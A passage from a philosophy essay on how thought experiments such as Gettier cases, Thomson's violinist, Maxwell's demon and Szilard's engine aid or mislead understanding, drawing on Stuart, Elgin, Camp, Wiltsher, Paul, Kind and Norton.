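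They have less to do with the Chinese Room, even though it is a story about a computer. The models that learned from images have something like the robot's camera, but Searle would reply, as he did about the robot, that an image file is just more symbols. Closer agreement with human ratings would not refute him either, because the room in his story already gives perfect answers.

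## What does the story give a reader beyond its argument?

Two readers can reach the same verdict on a story, for equally good reasons, and one can still come away understanding much more. So even if Norton is right that a story supports its conclusion no better than the bare argument does, the story may still add to a reader's understanding. Stuart (2018), in *How Thought Experiments Increase Understanding*, points out that illustrating a claim is different from justifying it, because we can illustrate false claims too.

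He distinguishes three kinds of understanding. Explanatory understanding is having an explanation of why something is so. Objectual understanding is grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, such as how global warming is connected to deforestation and greenhouse gases. Practical understanding is an ability, such as playing the guitar.

One of his examples is Darwin's answer to the objection that the eye is too complicated to have evolved. Darwin asks readers to imagine a single nerve that is sensitive to light, then a patch of such nerves, then muscles that focus the light, and so on up to a complete eye. Readers come to see what it would mean for a complicated organ to evolve, and biologists can try the same approach on other organs, though the story does not prove that eyes evolved in this way, or at all.

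### Why a fiction can work like a sample

Catherine Elgin's account of how fictions illuminate starts with ordinary samples. A tailor's swatch of herringbone tweed exemplifies the pattern, meaning that it has the pattern and draws attention to it. The swatch is also square and frayed at the edges, but customers know it isn't a sample of squareness.

In *Making Manifest*, Elgin (2011) argues that scientific experiments work in the same way. To find out whether bisphenol-A, a chemical used in plastics, causes cancer, scientists keep genetically identical mice in the same conditions and give half of them massive doses of it. Mice don't live like this in the wild, but the experiment holds everything else constant so that any effect of the chemical stands out. Elgin calls the result a "telling instance". How scientists interpret it depends on background assumptions, such as that mice resemble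 other mammals in the ways that matter. If the exposed mice also gained weight, scientists might ignore this at first and reconsider it after discovering a link between obesity and cancer.

Gettier's story seems artificial in a similar way. In everyday life, lucky guesses are mixed up with half-remembered evidence. Gettier leaves out such complications, so Smith's luck is easy to see.

Smith, however, does not exist, so unlike a swatch of real tweed, he cannot be an instance of anything. Elgin says that scientific models share the features they exemplify with the things they represent, and can differ from them in other respects. This is how a strictly false idealisation can give insight. Gettier's story could likewise share a pattern with real cases, in which something unrelated to the evidence for a belief makes it true. According to Briesen (2021), in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*,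 Elgin's wider theory shifts attention from knowledge and truth to a "non-factive" kind of understanding, which does not have to consist of truths.

### Seeing the same facts differently

Elisabeth Camp thinks a story can also reorganise what someone already believes. Suppose a friend says that it's as if Jane had a puppy who died when she was little, and she still thinks it was her fault. You both know there was no puppy, but you may now connect Jane's pessimism, her habit of blaming herself and her deference to authority, which had seemed unrelated.

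Camp (2020), in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, calls such a story a frame. A frame expresses a perspective, which guides what we notice and remember about something and how we explain and respond to it. For Camp, a feature is prominent if it comes to mind quickly, and central if giving it up would make us rethink a lot. Donald Trump's hair is prominent, but we can think of it as having little to do with who he is.

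Thomson's violinist can give a reader a new way of seeing pregnancy without teaching them any new facts. A reader who had thought mainly about whether a fetus is a person may start to notice that someone's body is keeping someone else alive, and treat consent as central.

Camp compares taking up a perspective to seeing a well-known drawing as either a young woman or an old one. Someone can learn that the young woman's necklace is the old woman's mouth and still not see the old woman. Similarly, a reader could list everything a perspective makes prominent or central without thinking in that way. If she is right, a list of premises could include everything that Thomson's reader comes to notice without getting anyone to notice it.

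This is a good reason to doubt that a bare argument gives readers everything the story does, but not to think that they need mental imagery. Camp distinguishes make-believe, in which we conjure up things that are not there, from trying on a frame, in which we look again at assumptions that we hold fixed. A frame can therefore change how we see Jane without our picturing a puppy.

### Maxwell's demon

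According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy grows as differences in temperature even out, so the law implies that a lukewarm gas will not separate by itself into a hot part and a cold part. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained heat as the motion of molecules. There were too many to follow one by one, so he used statistics, and realised that the law depends on treating molecules in bulk.

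To make this point, in 1871 Maxwell imagined a being, now known as Maxwell's demon, who can follow every molecule. The demon guards a hole in a wall that divides a vessel of gas, and opens it to let fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other.

Suppose each side has four molecules, two with one unit of energy and two with three. The average is two units on both sides, so the temperatures are equal. The demon lets the two fast molecules on the left move to the right, and the two slow ones on the right move to the left. Now the left side has four slow molecules, averaging one unit, and the right side has four fast ones, averaging three. The total is still sixteen units. A refrigerator also moves heat from a colder place to a hotter one, but it needs power, and the demon does no work.

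Norton writes in *The Worst Thought Experiment* that Maxwell did not see the demon as a threat to the second law of thermodynamics, because his point was that we lack the demon's powers. Stuart spells out the puzzle this leaves. If we could break the law in principle, why does nobody do it in practice? And if something always stops us, why isn't that a matter of principle?

Murphy thinks Maxwell wants us to solve the puzzle by taking the demon's place and picturing the molecules from there. We then understand that we never see the law broken because we cannot track and sort individual molecules. Stuart, whom she quotes, admits that it is hard to imagine seeing molecules, but says we can easily imagine controlling a sliding door while things like rubber balls fly around us.

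The demon's position matters because of what he can do there, and how it feels to be him makes no difference. Readers can learn what he can do from a description, such as the one with eight molecules, or from a diagram of two boxes with arrows between them. They also don't need the demon to see why a gas does not sort itself by chance. If ten molecules move freely, the chance of finding all of them in the left half of the vessel at a given moment is 1 in 1,024. For a hundred it is less than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, and an ordinary sample of gas has about 10<sup>24</sup> molecules.

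Murphy supports her view by citing the philosopher Henk de Regt, who says that visualising a theory is an effective way to understand it because we use our visual abilities every day. That is plausible, but it shows only that visualising helps. According to Stuart's *Imagination: A Sine Qua Non of Science* (2017), the physicist Paul Dirac considered pictures in physics redundant and even dangerous, and he understood quantum mechanics about as well as anyone.

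A description may also be worse than the story because it can leave readers with nothing to do. Stuart thinks people gain practical understanding from open-ended prompts that make them work something out. A question, riddle, analogy or diagram can do this as well as a story.

### What students and scientists learn from them

Much of the evidence about learning comes from physics classes. Stuart describes several studies by Athanasios Velentzas and Krystallia Halkia. In one, they taught 40 school students the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics using Werner Heisenberg's thought experiment about a microscope that disturbs the particle it is used to observe. The students worked through it mostly by themselves, with guiding questions. Two weeks later, many of them showed on a test that they understood the principle as more than a fact about microscopes.

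Another study used Newton's cannon, a thought experiment in which a cannon on a very high mountain fires horizontally. The faster the ball goes, the further it lands, and if it is fast enough, the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls, so it goes into orbit. Students who had been unable to connect thrown objects with orbiting ones could then answer test questions about them, including some that went well beyond the example.

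Velentzas and Halkia also tried a computer simulation of the cannon. They found it useful but thought the imagined version was better for teaching, because a student using the simulation can choose a speed and wait, while a student without it has to work out what will happen and why. John Gilbert and Miriam Reiner make a related complaint that textbooks often give the conclusion first, so students only follow along.

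These studies suggest that students learn from working through a thought experiment. They do not show that a story teaches more than a good explanation followed by exercises, and Stuart doesn't mention a comparison class that learned the same principles that way.

People also invent thought experiments without being asked. When researchers gave hard mechanics problems to school students, undergraduates and people with doctoral training, the three groups invented about the same number of thought experiments. The school students and undergraduates mostly replaced the object in the problem with something more familiar. The doctoral group often removed or exaggerated a variable instead, much as the scientists in Elgin's example exaggerate the dose. All three groups used thought experiments mainly to explain their ideas, though undergraduates used them as proof more than the others did.

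Working scientists behave similarly. In one study, they made up small "what if" cases when they were unsure how to interpret their data. In another, they manipulated spatial representations in their heads more often than on their computers. This is some evidence that scientists use spatial imagery, but not that they need it. Stuart concludes that imagination is indispensable to science, but his definition of imagination includes thinking about absent things without any image, so his conclusion doesn't imply that images are indispensable.

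### Is imagining ever the best way to learn something?

Nick Wiltsher doubts that imagination has any goal of its own in the pursuit of knowledge. For example, the claim that only empathy gives us empathetic understanding is circular if "empathetic understanding" means whatever understanding empathy gives. If it means ordinary understanding of what it's like to be another person, Wiltsher points out that there are other ways to get it, since "you could, after all, just ask them".

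He also argues that other methods work better. Imagining is deliberate, which makes it slow and prone to error, and it gives us a particular scene that we still have to interpret. It is also unclear what imagining adds, since if I know enough about you to imagine your life accurately, I may already know whatever the imagining would teach me.

The demon example supports him to some extent, since the calculation about molecules is more general than any scene at a sliding door. The classroom studies are harder to reconcile with his view. If students who are simply told a conclusion tend to be unable to use it, then telling them is quicker but achieves less. Wiltsher could answer that the students benefit from thinking hard, whether or not they imagine anything.

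He still sees value in the activity of imagining itself. It can be enjoyable, and it lets us work things out instead of taking someone's word for them. Trying to imagine another person's perspective also involves paying attention to them and caring about them. He calls his reasons for the two sceptical claims hunches, and they are persuasive as hunches. If he is right, someone who tries to imagine spending nine months attached to the violinist might learn little beyond what the text implies, but could still be treating the person in that bed with more care.

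McComb (2020), in *Thought Experiments & Literary Learning*, makes a similar distinction between thought experiments and novels. In Dostoevsky's *Demons*, a character asks the narrator to imagine standing under a stone the size of a house. They agree that the stone would not hurt if it fell, but that anyone standing under it would fear the pain. McComb thinks that if we read this as a thought experiment, we use the fear only to reach the conclusion, but if we read it as part of a novel, feeling the fear is also an end in itself.

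### What nobody can tell you

Asking people about an experience may not be enough if it is new to you. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning they teach us something we cannot learn without having them. Kind discusses several of Paul's examples. One is "ordinary Mary", who has lived in a black-and-white room like Jackson's Mary but knows no special science. Others are tasting durian, a fruit quite unlike most others, and having a child. Having a child can also be personally transformative, because it may change what a person cares about most. Paul asks how anyone can rationally choose to become a parent if they cannot know what it will be like.

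Paul thinks a childless person cannot learn what parental love is like by reading, however much they read, or by imagining it. On her view, a story can remind readers of experiences they have had, but it cannot make up for one they lack.

Kind replies that it is hard to say which experiences are new in the relevant sense. Climbers say Everest changed their lives, but an experienced climber has been on other high and dangerous mountains. Someone who has never had a child may have loved parents, friends, a partner and a dog. Kind thinks this person could use these experiences as scaffolding, adding to them and taking things away until they reach something like parental love.

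She also argues that imagining is a skill that few people practise. Her son tried a trick serve in table tennis hundreds or thousands of times before he could do it about one time in three, whereas prospective parents may give up on imagining parental love after a few seconds. We should therefore judge what people can imagine by those who are good at it. The inventor Nikola Tesla said he could design a device entirely in his head and give workers the measurements of parts that would fit together.

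This makes it plausible that we can imagine more than Paul allows. But Tesla's workers could check whether the parts fitted, and nobody can check an imagined feeling that way before having the child. Afterwards, the parent has to compare the real feeling with a memory of what they imagined. Kind reports that the few people in her audiences who had seriously tried to imagine it said they got it about right, which is weak evidence. She also admits she doesn't know whether imagining a kind of love produces the same feeling as having it.

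Thomson's story is a more favourable case than Mary's, because a reader who has never spent nine months in bed may have spent a week there with flu and can build on that experience. The text can prompt the reader to draw on it but can't supply it.

### When a vivid story misleads

A feeling of insight is a poor measure of understanding. In 2012 the website Edge asked 192 people for their favourite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation, and 21 of them chose a well-known thought experiment. Their choices show how much people like thought experiments, but people can also like explanations that are bad.

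Stuart (2016), in *Taming theory with thought experiments*, suggests testing understanding as teachers already do, by asking whether readers can say what an idea means and apply it to new cases. Someone who has understood Gettier's story should be able to invent another case of being right by luck. Someone who has understood the demon should be able to say that if he opened the hole at random, the two sides would on average stay at the same temperature.

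But people can also apply a mistaken idea fluently. Norton's candidate for the worst thought experiment in science is one that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1929, based on Maxwell's demon. A being slides a partition into the middle of a chamber containing a single molecule, trapping the molecule on one side. The molecule bounces off the partition and pushes it back like a piston, which lifts a weight, and heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses. The being then removes the partition and starts again. Each cycle turns heat entirely into work and lowers the entropy of the surroundings by k log 2, or about 0.69k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Repeating the cycle would therefore break the second law of thermodynamics.

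Szilard proposed that the being has to find out which side the molecule is on, and that doing so creates at least as much entropy as the engine removes. Later physicists attributed this entropy to erasing the being's record of the answer. Information theorists use the same formula for a choice between two equally likely signals, and many people have taken the match as a sign of a deep connection between heat and information.

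Norton thinks the story makes a mistake easy to miss. The engine runs on the random thermal motion of its molecule, but Szilard's readers imagine a partition that stays still. Any partition light enough for one molecule to push would jiggle too, and the lighter it was, the faster it would move. Steadying it creates entropy. Making a single step twenty times as likely to be finished as to be undone creates at least k log 20, or about 3k. That is over four times the entropy the engine is supposed to remove in a whole cycle, and each cycle has several steps. So the engine fails whatever the being knows. Before the First World War, Marian Smoluchowski had already given this explanation for the failure of mechanical demons, including a trapdoor on a light spring, which has no memory to erase.

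Most physicists who write about the subject accept the explanation based on erasure, and Norton rejects a 2012 experiment that was presented as confirming it. But his point about the partition is convincing. Szilard can leave out details irrelevant to what his story exemplifies, such as the colour of the chamber, but not thermal motion, because that is what the story is about. Picturing the engine more vividly would not reveal the mistake, because a partition that stays still is easy to picture.

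Imagining ourselves in the position of Maxwell's original demon can also mislead us into thinking that a sufficiently skilful being could break the second law, and that only our clumsiness stops us. Norton argues that no physical being could break it, because its own parts would jiggle as well and because a basic theorem of classical mechanics rules it out. The demon still illustrates Maxwell's point that the law is statistical, but our lack of its skill is not the whole reason we never see the law broken.

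Norton adds in a note that thought experiments in science are usually illuminating or at least harmless, whereas those in philosophy, such as zombies, are "a locus of misdirection and deception". That criticism is too harsh on Gettier, whose readers can compare Smith with plenty of real people who were right by luck. It is fairer to zombies, because we have no established theory of consciousness to check them against. Physicists could check Szilard's partition against an established theory of heat, much as we can check the luminous room against the theory of light.
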